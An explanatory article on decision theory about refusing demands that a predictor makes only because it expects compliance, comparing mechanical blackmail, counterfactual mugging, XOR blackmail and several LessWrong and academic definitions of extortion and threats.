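# Refusing demands that exist only because compliance was predicted: the "no worse off than if never modeled" criterion

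## Predictors, demands and the proposed rule

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes, including when others can predict its choices. A blackmailer who can predict her targets' responses may make a demand only because she expects the target to comply, and never approach someone who was sure to refuse. Since about 2010, writers on decision theory have discussed a rule for such cases: refuse if the other party would have done no harm had it predicted refusal, and otherwise comply. The rule usually comes with a second idea, that an agent should end up no worse off than if the other party had never thought about the agent.

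The distinction behind the rule came up in May 2011 on LessWrong, a web forum on rationality and decision theory. It arose in the comments on *The Aliens have Landed!*, a short story by the user TimFreeman in which a few thousand alien spheres torture simulated people and will continue until humanity marches into death camps. Commenters argued about how extortion differs from trade. One suggested that trade exchanges a benefit for a benefit, while an extortionist asks for a benefit in return for not doing harm. Another thought this was not quite right and replied with two versions of a story about a noisy neighbour.

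In the first version, you complain to your neighbour about his loud music. He says he did not mean to disturb you and simply loves it loud, but will turn it down for $10. In the second, he admits that he plays it loudly so that people will pay him to stop, and he again asks for $10. The target is the agent who receives a demand and must pay or refuse. In both versions, the target's options are loud music, or quiet and $10 less. The commenter's distinction was that if no deal were possible, the first neighbour would still play his music loudly, while the second would have no reason to make any noise. The target therefore has reason to wish the second neighbour had never thought of the offer. According to another comment in the thread, you cannot tell extortion from trade by reading a payoff table.

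### Predictors

The second neighbour needs only a rough idea that people tend to pay, but decision theorists usually give the other party a much more accurate forecast. They use "predictor" to mean a party that forecasts what the target would do and acts on the forecast. The best-known example comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute restate in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). An agent stands in front of a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The predictor, who has been right 99% of the time, put the million in the opaque box if and only if she forecast that the agent would leave the transparent box behind. She has already left, so nothing the agent does now can change what is in the boxes, but what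 she put in the opaque box depended on her forecast of this choice.

A prediction can depend on the same reasoning as the target's decision without any signal running backwards in time. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this connection with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, and neither influences the other. They agree because they carry out the same calculation. Similarly, a predictor's accurate model of the target, whether a mental picture, a page of notes or a computer simulation, works through the same decision as the target and arrives at the same answer. A cruder model weakens this connection but doesn't remove it, just as a calculator that occasionally fails still gives good evidence of the right sum.

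They call this connection subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from plain correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink had the Parisian owner bought a green one. But if the target's way of deciding had led to a different answer, a good forecast would have been different too. This claim is hard to make exact because a fixed procedure can only give the answer it gives. Supposing that it gives another is supposing something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equaling anything but 7336. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) hold that reasoning about predictors requires logical counterfactuals, and acknowledge that nobody has yet given a fully satisfactory formal account of them.

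The two parties do not need to communicate, because the dependence runs through a model. The LessWrong wiki describes acausal trade, in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and may have no direct evidence that the other exists. They may live too far apart for light to travel between them, or one may live in the other's future. Such agents cannot use reputation or retaliation to enforce the trade. Each does its part because it expects that the other has predicted whether it would.

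Demands can acquire force in the same way. Suppose a distant party wants something from the target and is able to harm something the target cares about. It models the target and finds that the target would comply on working out that the harm depended on its conduct. For that reason alone, the distant party resolves to do the harm if the target does not comply. The target, modelling the distant party, works this out and now has a motive to comply, even though the two have never communicated. An acausal demand is a demand whose force comes from the predictor's model of the target, with or without any communication between them. A threatener is a predictor that backs a demand with a harm it will do if the target refuses. Distant threateners have nothing to gain by threatening a target that cannot reason about them, much as, on the wiki's account, acausal trade fails when one side cannot predict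 the other.

### Policies

A predictor acts on what the target would do in a situation that may never arise. Because the target's actual behaviour may not show this, discussions of these problems focus on its policy, the rule that fixes what it does in every situation it might face, including ones that never occur. Someone who has never dealt with a blackmailer still has a policy towards blackmail, even if she has never put it into words, and a blackmailer deciding whether to write to her would want to know it.

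Soares and Fallenstein define a policy as a map from observations to actions and compare two ways of choosing an action. An agent can make an observation and then take the action that looks best given what it now knows, or it can first choose the best complete map and then take the action that the map assigns to its observation. The two methods usually lead to the same action, but they differ when someone else's behavior depends on the map. In those cases, according to Soares and Fallenstein, choosing the map does better. An agent that chooses maps can always pick one that makes it behave as the other kind of agent would, but an agent that chooses actions one at a time can't always behave as the best map would have it behave.

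The same contrast often appears as one between judging ex ante, before the target learns which situation it is in, and judging ex post, after it has learned. Receiving a blackmail letter changes the ex post question but not the ex ante one, because the choice of a policy already took the possibility of a letter into account.

### Two cases

This literature relies mainly on two thought experiments. In mechanical blackmail, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the target. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information and cost each of them $1,000,000 unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop the program, and the blackmailer cannot call it off. She wants the $1,000 but does not want to expose herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that the target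 will pay on receiving the blackmail letter it automatically sends. She is a perfect predictor. The target has received the letter and must decide whether to pay.

A similar, older case appears in the paper by Soares and Fallenstein, with larger sums and a more definite account of how the blackmailer makes the prediction. The target is an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market, and the blackmailer is a researcher who has obtained its source code and can work out from it what the agent will do. He has a virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once deployed, the virus lies dormant for a day and then activates unless he is paid $100 million. He is very averse to risk and will deploy it only if he is quite sure of being paid. In both cases the harm would also hurt the blackmailer, so the decision to make the threat depends heavily on the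 prediction. Neither blackmailer has any use for the program or the virus except as a way to get paid.

The other case, counterfactual mugging, comes from Vladimir Nesov's 2009 forum post of the same name. Omega, the usual name in these discussions for an extremely accurate predictor, tells the target that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the target $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the target would pay the $100 on tails. The target knows that Omega is completely honest.

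Nesov ruled out several other reasons to pay. The target will never meet Omega again, so paying cannot earn a reputation that brings in money later. It learned of the game only after the toss, so it could not bind itself in advance, for instance through a contract with a third party that would make it forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov also stipulated that the coin is deterministic, so no appreciable share of parallel worlds contains a luckier copy of the target. The target's choice affects nothing besides the $100. Nesov then asked readers whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning. Intuitions depend on how the problem is presented. The LessWrong wiki credits Yudkowsky with the point that most people say yes once Omega is a regular feature of the world and often asks people such questions.

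The cases are easier to compare if we write down what each predictor does for each forecast. A predictor's response function is the rule that maps its forecast to its act.

| Case | Forecast: the target would pay | Forecast: the target would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | Starts the program and so sends the demand for $1,000 | Does nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging, heads | Gives $10,000 | Gives nothing |
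| Counterfactual mugging, tails | Asks for $100 | Asks for $100 |

In mechanical blackmail, the forecast determines whether the target receives a demand, whereas in counterfactual mugging a coin flip determines that, and the forecast affects only what would have happened had the coin landed the other way. Paying the $1,000 blackmail demand stops a program that is already running, while paying Omega $100 buys nothing the target will ever receive. Despite the name, Omega threatens nobody and at worst withholds a gift.

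### The refusal test and the no-worse-off guarantee

The proposed rule, or refusal test, says that the target refuses a demand if the harmful act would not have happened had the predictor forecast refusal. Otherwise, the target complies.

The supposition in the middle of the rule concerns the forecast, and it is easy to confuse with a supposition about the refusal itself. In both versions of the neighbour story, the music stays on if the target keeps its $10 today, so supposing a refusal today doesn't distinguish the two men. If they had forecast refusal beforehand, the music lover would still be playing his records, but the other man would not be playing any music.

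Without its second half, the rule would amount to refusing everyone. A comment in the thread on *The Aliens have Landed!* already contained both halves. Its writer said that humanity should surrender if whether it surrenders has no influence on the probability that the aliens issue their ultimatum, and refuse if the aliens would be sufficiently less likely to issue it to a humanity that would not give in. This version of the refusal test uses probabilities instead of a yes or no answer.

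The other claim, the no-worse-off guarantee, requires the target's policy to leave the target at least as well off as it would have been had the predictor never modeled it (the never-modeled baseline). The guarantee does not specify how to respond to any particular demand. One checks it by comparing the outcome the policy brings about with the outcome in a world where the predictor had no model of the target. The details of that second world are open to dispute, since the predictor might be absent from it, or present and guessing.

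The refusal test and the guarantee can disagree, but mechanical blackmail shows why people often treat them as one claim. A blackmailer who forecasts refusal does nothing, and she would presumably also do nothing if she had never studied the target, so the target fares the same either way. Another threatener might do the harm whatever it had forecast. Under the refusal test the target then pays, because a forecast of refusal would not have prevented anything. If this threatener would have left alone anyone it had never modeled, the target that pays is still worse off than if it had never been modeled, and the guarantee fails.

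Neither claim has a standard formulation, and "no worse off than if never modeled" is a description, not an established name. Yudkowsky and Soares derive the right response to blackmail from a general theory of choice, so they need no separate rule about threats. Other writers' wording varies. In the discussion under Mikhail Samin's post *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, one commenter proposed that a statement is a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than never having made it. Otherwise he is only promising to do what suits him, as when a bank says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage. Someone replied that the test is motive, and that a person who acts in his own interest, and not to make you do something, is not threatening you, provided nobody shaped his interests for that purpose. When another participant asked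 for a formal version from which one could derive such results mathematically, someone recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem at a party. That is hearsay, but it fits what Soares and Fallenstein had written about logical counterfactuals.

The choice of wording matters even in the neighbour example. Suppose the second neighbour doesn't mind the noise and makes it only to get the $10. He loses nothing by carrying on, so he has made no threat by the first commenter's definition. But his motive is still to be paid, and he would never have switched the music on if he had predicted refusal.

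## Why refusing pays when the predictor is never wrong

Under the refusal test, the target should refuse the blackmailer, whose demand depends on her forecast, and pay Omega, whose request does not. We can check both results by comparing the target's expected payoffs from refusing and paying, calculated before any letter arrives or any coin lands.

### Comparing the policies

A predictor who never errs always forecasts what the target would do. To value a policy, we assume she has forecast it correctly, use her response function to find what she does, and see what the target ends up with. In mechanical blackmail, forecast and conduct could in principle combine in four ways.

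| Blackmailer's forecast | What the target would do with a letter | Target's result | Possible if she never errs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Pay | Loses $1,000 | Yes |
| Pay | Refuse | Loses $1,000,000 | No |
| Refuse | Pay | Loses nothing | No |
| Refuse | Refuse | Loses nothing | Yes |

A policy of paying therefore costs $1,000 and a policy of refusing costs nothing. The $1,000,000 loss would occur only if the blackmailer threatened someone who refuses, which can't happen when the predictor is never wrong, so its size doesn't affect the comparison. Refusing would still be better if the blackmailer asked for $1 and threatened a loss of $1 billion.

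In counterfactual mugging there is also a coin to average over. A target whose policy is to pay receives $10,000 on heads and hands over $100 on tails, so it expects

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

A target whose policy is to refuse gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. The amounts matter here, because if Omega offered only $50 on heads, a target who pays would lose $25 on average, and refusing would be the better policy. The target should still pay under the refusal test, which depends only on whether a forecast of refusal would have prevented a harm. The test and the comparison of the two policies give the same answer in Nesov's version because the prize is much larger than the request.

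Both calculations are ex ante. Once the coin has landed tails, the payer is $100 poorer, and once the letter has come, the refuser faces a loss of $1,000,000. So we still need an argument that the target should act on the earlier calculation after seeing the coin or receiving the letter.

### The agent you would build

Soares and Fallenstein first ask how the stock-trading agent would respond to the researcher with the virus if it followed causal decision theory, the standard theory among academic decision theorists. Such an agent picks the action with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the action cannot affect. Once the researcher has deployed the virus, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher deploys the virus because he has read the agent's source code and can work out that it will pay.

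Then they ask what kind of agent a person would want to build, knowing that it might meet such a researcher. The builder chooses between an agent that always pays and one that never pays, without assuming that the virus has already been released. The researcher would blackmail the agent that always pays and leave the other alone, so the builder should make the one that never pays.

Causal decision theory also recommends building an agent that refuses, because building one causes the researcher to forecast refusal. An agent that followed the theory and knew that someone was about to steal its source code would even pay to bind itself to refuse. Yet once the demand arrives, the theory recommends paying, even though the agent's preferences haven't changed. Soares and Fallenstein take this reversal as a sign that something is wrong with the theory. They propose that the agent choose the best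 policy and act on it. The best policy is to refuse on seeing the virus, so an agent that sees it refuses.

A causal agent can fail to adopt this method in advance even when doing so would protect it. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant they call retro blackmail. The researcher already holds the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. Rewriting itself to refuse would help, because the researcher could work out from the original code that the agent would do so. A causal agent declines because it reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the researcher infers from a copy he already has. If it is sure that he expects no rewriting, it takes the virus as given, so rewriting itself would only raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that it would pay $49 million to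 avoid the rewrite.

Choosing policies is therefore not enough. The agent also has to suppose that the researcher's forecast would have differed had its own decision differed. Counterfactual mugging shows that this supposition is not enough by itself either. Timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky proposed in 2010, ties the forecast to the decision, yet its followers refuse to pay Omega, according to the terminology notes in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, which give this failure as a reason why later theories replaced it. (An older wiki entry, *Counterfactual Mugging*, lists the theory's answer as undefined.) An agent that ties its decision to the forecast but takes the toss as settled considers only the $100 it would lose. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines policy choice with the link between forecast and decision, and its followers choose as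 they would have bound themselves to choose before observing anything. They refuse the blackmailer and pay Omega, while a causal agent does the reverse.

### Refusing with the letter in hand

Yudkowsky and Soares build both ideas into functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. In mechanical blackmail, the function's input is the letter, and the agent compares what would happen if the output were to pay with what would happen if it were to refuse.

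If the function gives "pay" when the input is a letter, the blackmailer forecasts payment and almost certainly sends the letter, and the agent loses $1,000. If it gives "refuse", a letter would almost certainly lead to a loss of $1,000,000, but the probability that the blackmailer sends one is about zero. The agent does better in the second case, so it refuses.

Even with the letter in front of it, the agent considers refusing by picturing a world in which the letter never came. Yudkowsky and Soares answer the objection that this ignores evidence by saying that the agent uses the letter to determine which output to ask about. Without a letter, it would have asked what the function should output when there is no letter. It does not use the letter to rule out worlds in which the blackmailer stayed quiet. The same method gives the right result for Omega. On hearing "tails", the agent asks what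 the function should output when the coin lands tails, still counts both possible outcomes of the toss, and gets an expected value of $4,950 for paying.

The agent can reason this way without false beliefs about the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined worlds to notes on scratch paper, which the agent uses to rank its options and then throws away. They also consider the objection that such an agent is deluded because it acts as though it could control an abstract function and past events. They reply that a causal agent in a deterministic world has the same problem, since it compares several actions when only one will ever happen. When a causal agent regrets a choice against a perfect predictor, it imagines that the predictor got this one forecast wrong, whereas a functional agent imagines having seen something different. The reply shows at most that the two theories share this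 problem. It gives no reason to prefer one impossible supposition to the other, and logical counterfactuals still lack a satisfactory formal account.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's two further arguments for refusing starts from binding commitments. A causal agent would pay for a device that forced it to refuse. So would an agent that followed evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. A critic can agree that binding yourself is rational but deny that this makes it rational to refuse without being bound, because a target that receives a letter and has no such device can still pay, and would save $999,000 by doing so.

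The other argument compares blackmail with a rescue. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds someone dying in the desert and offers a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the payment, but she is very good at telling whether the promise is sincere. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, she is right 99% of the time, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If she is never wrong, someone who pays loses $1,000 and someone who refuses loses the equivalent of $1,000,000, so paying is the better policy. The refusal test gives the same result, because a driver who predicted refusal would have left the hitchhiker in the desert.

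The passenger who has reached the city is in much the same position as the target who has received the letter. She would now lose nothing by keeping the $1,000. Causal and evidential agents both keep it, so the driver never picks them up. Many people still feel that the rational passenger pays. Anyone who agrees has already let a past prediction bear on a choice that affects only the future. The comparison is not decisive, because the hitchhiker case has moral overtones, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. A person might pay out of gratitude, or because she promised, without accepting that the prediction matters.

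### The letter has already arrived

Many readers find the recommendation absurd at this point. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, explained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) why he had found the theory unconvincing. Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Schwarz thought you should obviously pay. A person who never pays would probably not have received the demand, but he could not see how that was relevant: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He stipulated that you are certain never to face anything similar again, so refusing cannot serve as a warning to others. Applied to mechanical blackmail, the objection is that refusing now costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, whatever led to the letter.

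A commenter under the post replied that Schwarz was describing something impossible. A perfect blackmailer does not send letters to refusers, so the bad outcome never happens to anyone who follows the policy. This is correct for a perfect predictor, and it is why the $1,000,000 is left out of the comparison of policies. Schwarz answered that he had meant a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible. Such a blackmailer occasionally writes to a refuser, who then suffers the loss.

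The reply that a refuser's loss is impossible is also awkward when the predictor is never wrong. If only payers receive letters, a target holding a letter can conclude that it will pay, and it is hard to see what advice could still help it. To treat this as a choice, we have to let the target suppose something impossible, either that the blackmailer made a mistake or that there was never a letter. Schwarz's objection relies on the first supposition and functional decision theory on the second. The reply does not settle which one to use.

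In forum discussions of the objection, other defenders of refusal distinguish order in time from logical order. The letter came before the target's decision, but the decision comes first logically, because the blackmailer sent the letter because of what the target would do on reading it. On this view, treating the letter as fixed gets the dependence backwards. They add that a target that always treats its observations as settled is easy to exploit, because anyone who knows this can arrange for it to observe whatever will make it pay.

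I think the point about order describes the set-up correctly, and Schwarz need not deny it. He holds that how a situation came about is generally irrelevant to which choice is right in it. Someone can accept that the letter depended on her decision and still say that she cannot now change the fact that it came. The dependence gives her a reason to refuse only if a rational agent should choose as if it were settling everything that depends on its decision, including what has already happened. That premise is close to functional decision theory itself. The point about exploitation gives a good reason to want to be a refuser, which Schwarz largely grants.

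Another reply questions whether the target knows that the letter is real. To make her forecast, the blackmailer may have modelled the target receiving a letter, and the modelled target would reason just as the real one does. The LessWrong user dxu, whom a reader quoted under Schwarz's post, argued that the person who seems to be facing blackmail could be either the real target or the modelled one, and that the decision to pay or refuse determines which. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is the real version of himself and can do nothing to become merely hypothetical. Soares and Fallenstein make a milder claim than dxu's, that an agent choosing by policy acts as if it could not tell a real virus from the researcher's prediction of one.

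Even if the target suspects that it is the model, that may not be enough to make it refuse. Suppose it reasons causally, cares about the real target's money, and expects its counterpart to pay. If it is the model, refusing saves the real target $1,000. If it is real, refusing costs an extra $999,000. It should refuse only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the model. And if the blackmailer made her forecast by reading source code without running it, there may be no model that the target could be.

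### Which agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. They point out that agents who refuse lose less to blackmailers, and they think it would be strange if the correct theory of rationality left its followers poorer. Schwarz replies that this depends on what one compares. Of two agents who have both received a blackmail letter, the one who pays does far better. Over a whole lifetime, a known refuser may do better because fewer people try to blackmail her. Schwarz agrees that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that gathers the most utility over its lifetime. But he thinks a somewhat better test of a theory is how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about.

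Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, which they informally define as those where the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the dilemma. No theory can do well against someone who punishes people for following it. Schwarz objects that the limit favours their theory. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. In blackmail, the dispute is over where the dilemma begins. Refusing does better if the dilemma includes the blackmailer's decision whether to write, while paying does better if it begins with the open letter. Neither side has offered an argument for its starting point that the other must accept, and Schwarz acknowledges this about his own judgement that refusing is insane.

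Schwarz also suggests that a causal agent would refuse blackmail if it had a strong enough sense of pride to prefer ruining both itself and the blackmailer over submitting. Refusing would then have the best consequences by the agent's own values, and blackmailers who understood this would leave it alone. Schwarz thinks evolution may have given people something like this disposition. For blackmail, it works about as well as functional decision theory and needs no suppositions about impossible outputs. However, it gives no reason to pay Omega, since no one in that case has done anything to resent. The proud agent would also still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which Schwarz accepts because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

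### What the comparison takes for granted

The $1,000 advantage of refusing in mechanical blackmail depends on three features of the blackmailer. The first is that she never makes a mistake. If she did, some refusers would get letters, and the expected loss from refusing would be $1,000,000 multiplied by the probability that a refuser gets one.

Refusing pays partly because she acts on her forecast. If she started the program whatever she expected the target to do, a payer would lose $1,000 and a refuser would lose $1,000,000, so paying would be the better policy. The refusal test would give the same result.

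The remaining feature, her own share of the damage, explains why she acts on the forecast. If she expects payment, starting the program brings her $1,000, so she starts it. If she expects refusal, starting it would cost her $1,000,000, so she doesn't. Without that cost, she would still start the program when she expected payment, but she would also lose nothing by starting it when she expected refusal. She might then do it out of spite, or to frighten the next person on her list.

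## Turning "would not have acted" into a precise condition

Since some blackmailers would threaten even a target they expect to refuse, applying the refusal test means knowing what the predictor does after each forecast. Write B for her response function. B(pay) is the set of things she does if she forecasts that the target would pay, and B(refuse) is the set of things she does if she forecasts that it would refuse. In these terms the test is:

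*Refuse if the harmful act is in B(pay) and not in B(refuse). Otherwise pay.*

Stuart Armstrong, who posted several attempts to define blackmail on LessWrong in 2013, gave a case in which B is easy to work out. A car maker agrees to build a car for £100. The contract doesn't specify a colour, because black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150, and the buyer, who much prefers black, never imagined that the maker would choose green. The maker then credibly commits himself to painting the car green, at a heavy loss, unless she pays another £10. One reader answered that he would never try this on a buyer he believed ignored such threats. If so, the commitment to green is in B(pay) but not in B(refuse), and the buyer should refuse.

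Another reader pointed out that it would not be blackmail if green paint cost 50p, because the maker would save 50p by using it. He would then paint the car green even for a buyer he expected to refuse, so green paint is in both sets. The buyer should pay the £10 if a black car is worth that much more to her.

### Which act is the harmful one?

A blackmailer makes a demand, commits to a harm and carries out the harm if the target doesn't pay. In mechanical blackmail, she sends the letter, starts the program and, through the program, publishes the information. "The harmful act" could mean any of these, and the result of the test depends on which one we choose.

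Suppose "acted" means "published". If the blackmailer correctly forecasts payment, the target pays and the program stops, so publication is not in B(pay). The condition for refusing then fails, and the target pays the blackmailer the test was meant to defeat. The informal wording avoids this because it depends only on what would have followed a forecast of refusal.

Suppose "acted" refers to sending the letter. The letter is in B(pay) but not in B(refuse), so the target refuses, as it should. But a different blackmailer might start the program against everyone and write only to the people she expects to pay, since writing to the others would waste time. The letter is still in B(pay) alone, so the target refuses and loses $1,000,000, when a policy of paying would have cost $1,000.

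Demands that are easy to make cause the opposite mistake. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an article on threats as a source of large-scale suffering, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and for $500 Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob owns. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000. She loses nothing by asking, so she might make the demand whether or not she expects Bob to pay, but bind herself to press the button only if she expects him to pay. The demand is then in both sets and Bob pays, even though he would have faced only a request if Alice had predicted that he would refuse.

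The commitment gives the right result each time, provided we understand it as whatever makes the harm follow unless the target pays.

| Meaning of "harmful act" | Mechanical blackmail | Program started against everyone, letter sent only to expected payers | Alice asks everyone, commits only against expected payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The demand | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |
| The commitment | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
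| The harm itself | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| *Better policy* | *Refuse* | *Pay* | *Refuse* |

### A letter that threatens nothing

Even with the commitment as the harmful act, the test goes wrong on a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail. The name refers to the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. They adapted the case from a problem that Soares and Fallenstein call evidential blackmail, in which the stock-trading agent gets a message about a possible scandal and a request for $100 million.

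In the newer version, the target has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the target would pay her $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. In the letter, she explains that she sent it if and only if either the house is clean and the target will pay, or the house has termites and the target will not pay. The target receives the letter. If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities.

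| Target's policy | House has termites (probability e) | House is clean (probability 1 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

A policy of paying therefore costs e × $1,000,000 + (1 − e) × $1,000 on average, and a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000. If one house in a hundred has termites (e = 0.01), the payer expects to lose $10,990 and the refuser $10,000. Refusing is better whenever e is below 1, because the predictor's forecast affects who gets a letter but not whether a house has termites.

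Among people who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. An evidential agent therefore pays, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any competent predictor who knows this can take its money by sending it well-chosen good news. A causal agent refuses because nothing it does now affects the termites. A functional agent also refuses, but if it has termites and the letter, it reasons that had its answer been to pay, the letter would not have come and the termites would still be there.

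Under the refusal test, the target pays, because the predictor commits to no harm after either forecast and the condition for refusing therefore fails. Counting the termites as the harm doesn't change this, since they are equally likely after both forecasts.

The result is stranger if the letter is the harmful act, because the test then implies that the target should have the opposite of whichever policy it has. A target that would pay can infer that its house is clean. The predictor would not have written about a clean house if it had forecast refusal, so this target should refuse. A target that would refuse can infer that its house has termites. The predictor wrote to this target because it forecast refusal, so this target should pay.

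The instruction "otherwise pay" works for a threatener who will do the harm, whatever she forecasts, unless she is paid. But a target who follows it would also wrongly pay someone who asks for money while a misfortune happens nearby, a salesman who wants $1,000 for a $5 brush, and a bluffer who writes a blackmail letter but has no program and nothing to publish. Neither the salesman nor the bluffer has committed himself to any harm.

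### Definitions based on what others expect

LessWrong writers who tried to define extortion ran into similar difficulties, and some of their definitions handle the XOR letter better than the refusal test does. To compare them, let V(pay) and V(refuse) be the target's expected results when its policy is to pay or to refuse, respectively, and the predictor forecasts that policy correctly. In mechanical blackmail, V(pay) is a loss of $1,000 and V(refuse) is zero.

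In the May 2011 thread under *The Aliens have Landed!*, one commenter defined extortion as any offer whose maker knows that the recipient would probably do best if the maker had treated the offer, in advance, as certain to fail. In the terms used here, an offer is extortion if a policy of refusing is better for the target than a policy of paying, so that V(refuse) > V(pay), and the predictor knows this. The XOR letter qualifies, because refusers do better by (1 − e) × $1,000. Whether the predictor knows this may matter when we judge the person making the offer, but it doesn't affect which policy is better for the target.

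Another participant replied with a story about two housemates, a woman and a man, who care about a clean house almost equally. She has been doing all the chores, and she announces that she will go on strike unless they share the work. He realises too late that she would not have made the threat if he had convincingly committed himself to never doing chores. By the 2011 definition, she is an extortionist. The commenter who proposed the definition was nearly persuaded that it was faulty, but answered that she might have moved out, evicted him, or stopped cleaning anyway because she preferred a messy but fair household to a clean but unfair one.

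They disagree about what B(refuse) contains. If it includes the strike, the housemate does better by sharing the work. If she would have gone on scrubbing, V(refuse) is higher for him and her demand is extortion under the definition, however fair it is. Armstrong accepted this kind of result in a later post, writing that one can extort fair treatment from someone. Other replies in the thread involved deterrence, such as a negotiator who threatens a hostage-taker, which is also a problem for the refusal test.

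A discussion under *Implicit extortion*, a post about manipulators who harm their targets at a cost to themselves, produced a simpler criterion. You are worse off if others expect you to pay extorters, and better off if they expect you to pay trading partners. So a demand is extortion if V(pay) is less than V(refuse), and trade if it is greater. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion made nearly the same distinction, and added that the counterfactual should change our own behaviour, or what others believe about it, rather than the other party's decision to extort or trade.

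One objector saw no distinction, because people pay only when they expect to be better off than if they didn't. He thought rain could count as a threat to wet you unless you carry an umbrella. The reply was that a threat occurs because someone expects you to respond to it, whereas rain falls whether or not you would bring an umbrella. Rain is like the termites in that B(pay) and B(refuse) are the same. But an umbrella keeps the rain off, while $1,000 does nothing about termites, so only the umbrella is worth its price. The expectation criterion uses the difference between the two policies' results, so it accounts for both whether your policy affects the event and whether your response helps.

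The objector also listed awkward cases, including a storage company that will lock you out of your unit unless you pay $60. You can't tell from the payoffs alone what kind of demand this is. If the company wants to rent the unit to someone else, it would lock out a customer it expected to refuse, so the lockout is in B(refuse). If it invented the charge because customers tend to give in, the lockout is not in B(refuse).

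The criterion can count an ordinary hard bargain as extortion. Suppose you would pay up to $100 for a lamp, and the seller asks $60 because he expects you to agree. Had he expected you to refuse, he would have asked $30, so his prediction leaves you worse off. The criterion is therefore a poor definition of extortion, but following it is a good way to deal with this seller.

### Definitions based on what a threat costs

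Other definitions depend on the threatener's payoff after the target refuses. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a 1959 lecture that RAND later published, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Carrying out a threat is usually costly or irrational, so the threatener has to make the threat plausible enough. A LessWrong commenter gave a similar definition, learned from Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy*. Alice threatens Bob if she tells him she will respond to some action of his with one that harms them both. If the response would benefit her, Bob will assume she would do it anyway, so she can't use it as a threat.

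Alice's button fits this definition, since pressing it costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. The commenter's example was a company that tells a supplier to cut prices by 5% or lose its business. If the company has found a seller who is 5% cheaper, leaving is in its interest and its message is a useful warning. If it hopes never to have to leave, the message is a threat. The cost of carrying out the harm is evidence about B. A company that would lose money by leaving probably wouldn't leave a supplier it expected to hold firm, so leaving is probably not in B(refuse).

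This evidence can mislead, because the definition concerns what the threatener prefers after a refusal, while B(refuse) concerns what she would have done if she had foreseen one. In the same discussion, the commenter described an armed robber who would rather shoot a man who resists than walk away. By the game-theoretic definition, she is warning him of a danger, not making a threat. But if she would have picked another house had she expected him to resist, she is absent from B(refuse), and by the refusal test he should resist. Conversely, someone who carries out costly threats out of spite, whatever she predicted, makes a threat by the game-theoretic definition, but her harm is in B(refuse).

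The definition is also very broad. Suppose two people must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. If one says he will reject less than half, that counts as a threat, since rejecting an offer of $4 costs both of them money. The other person's "$4 or nothing" is a threat too. We can't use B to decide who is threatening whom, because we have to choose which of them is the predictor before we can write B down.

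In Armstrong's comic story *Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail*, the Baron holds letters that would embarrass both him and his lover, the Countess. He instructs an Acolyte to publish them unless she gives him her priceless vase. This seems a perfect example of blackmail, and Armstrong draws a definition from it. The Baron does something bad for himself, which makes sense only if it forces the Countess into an action that benefits him, and she would much rather he couldn't do it.

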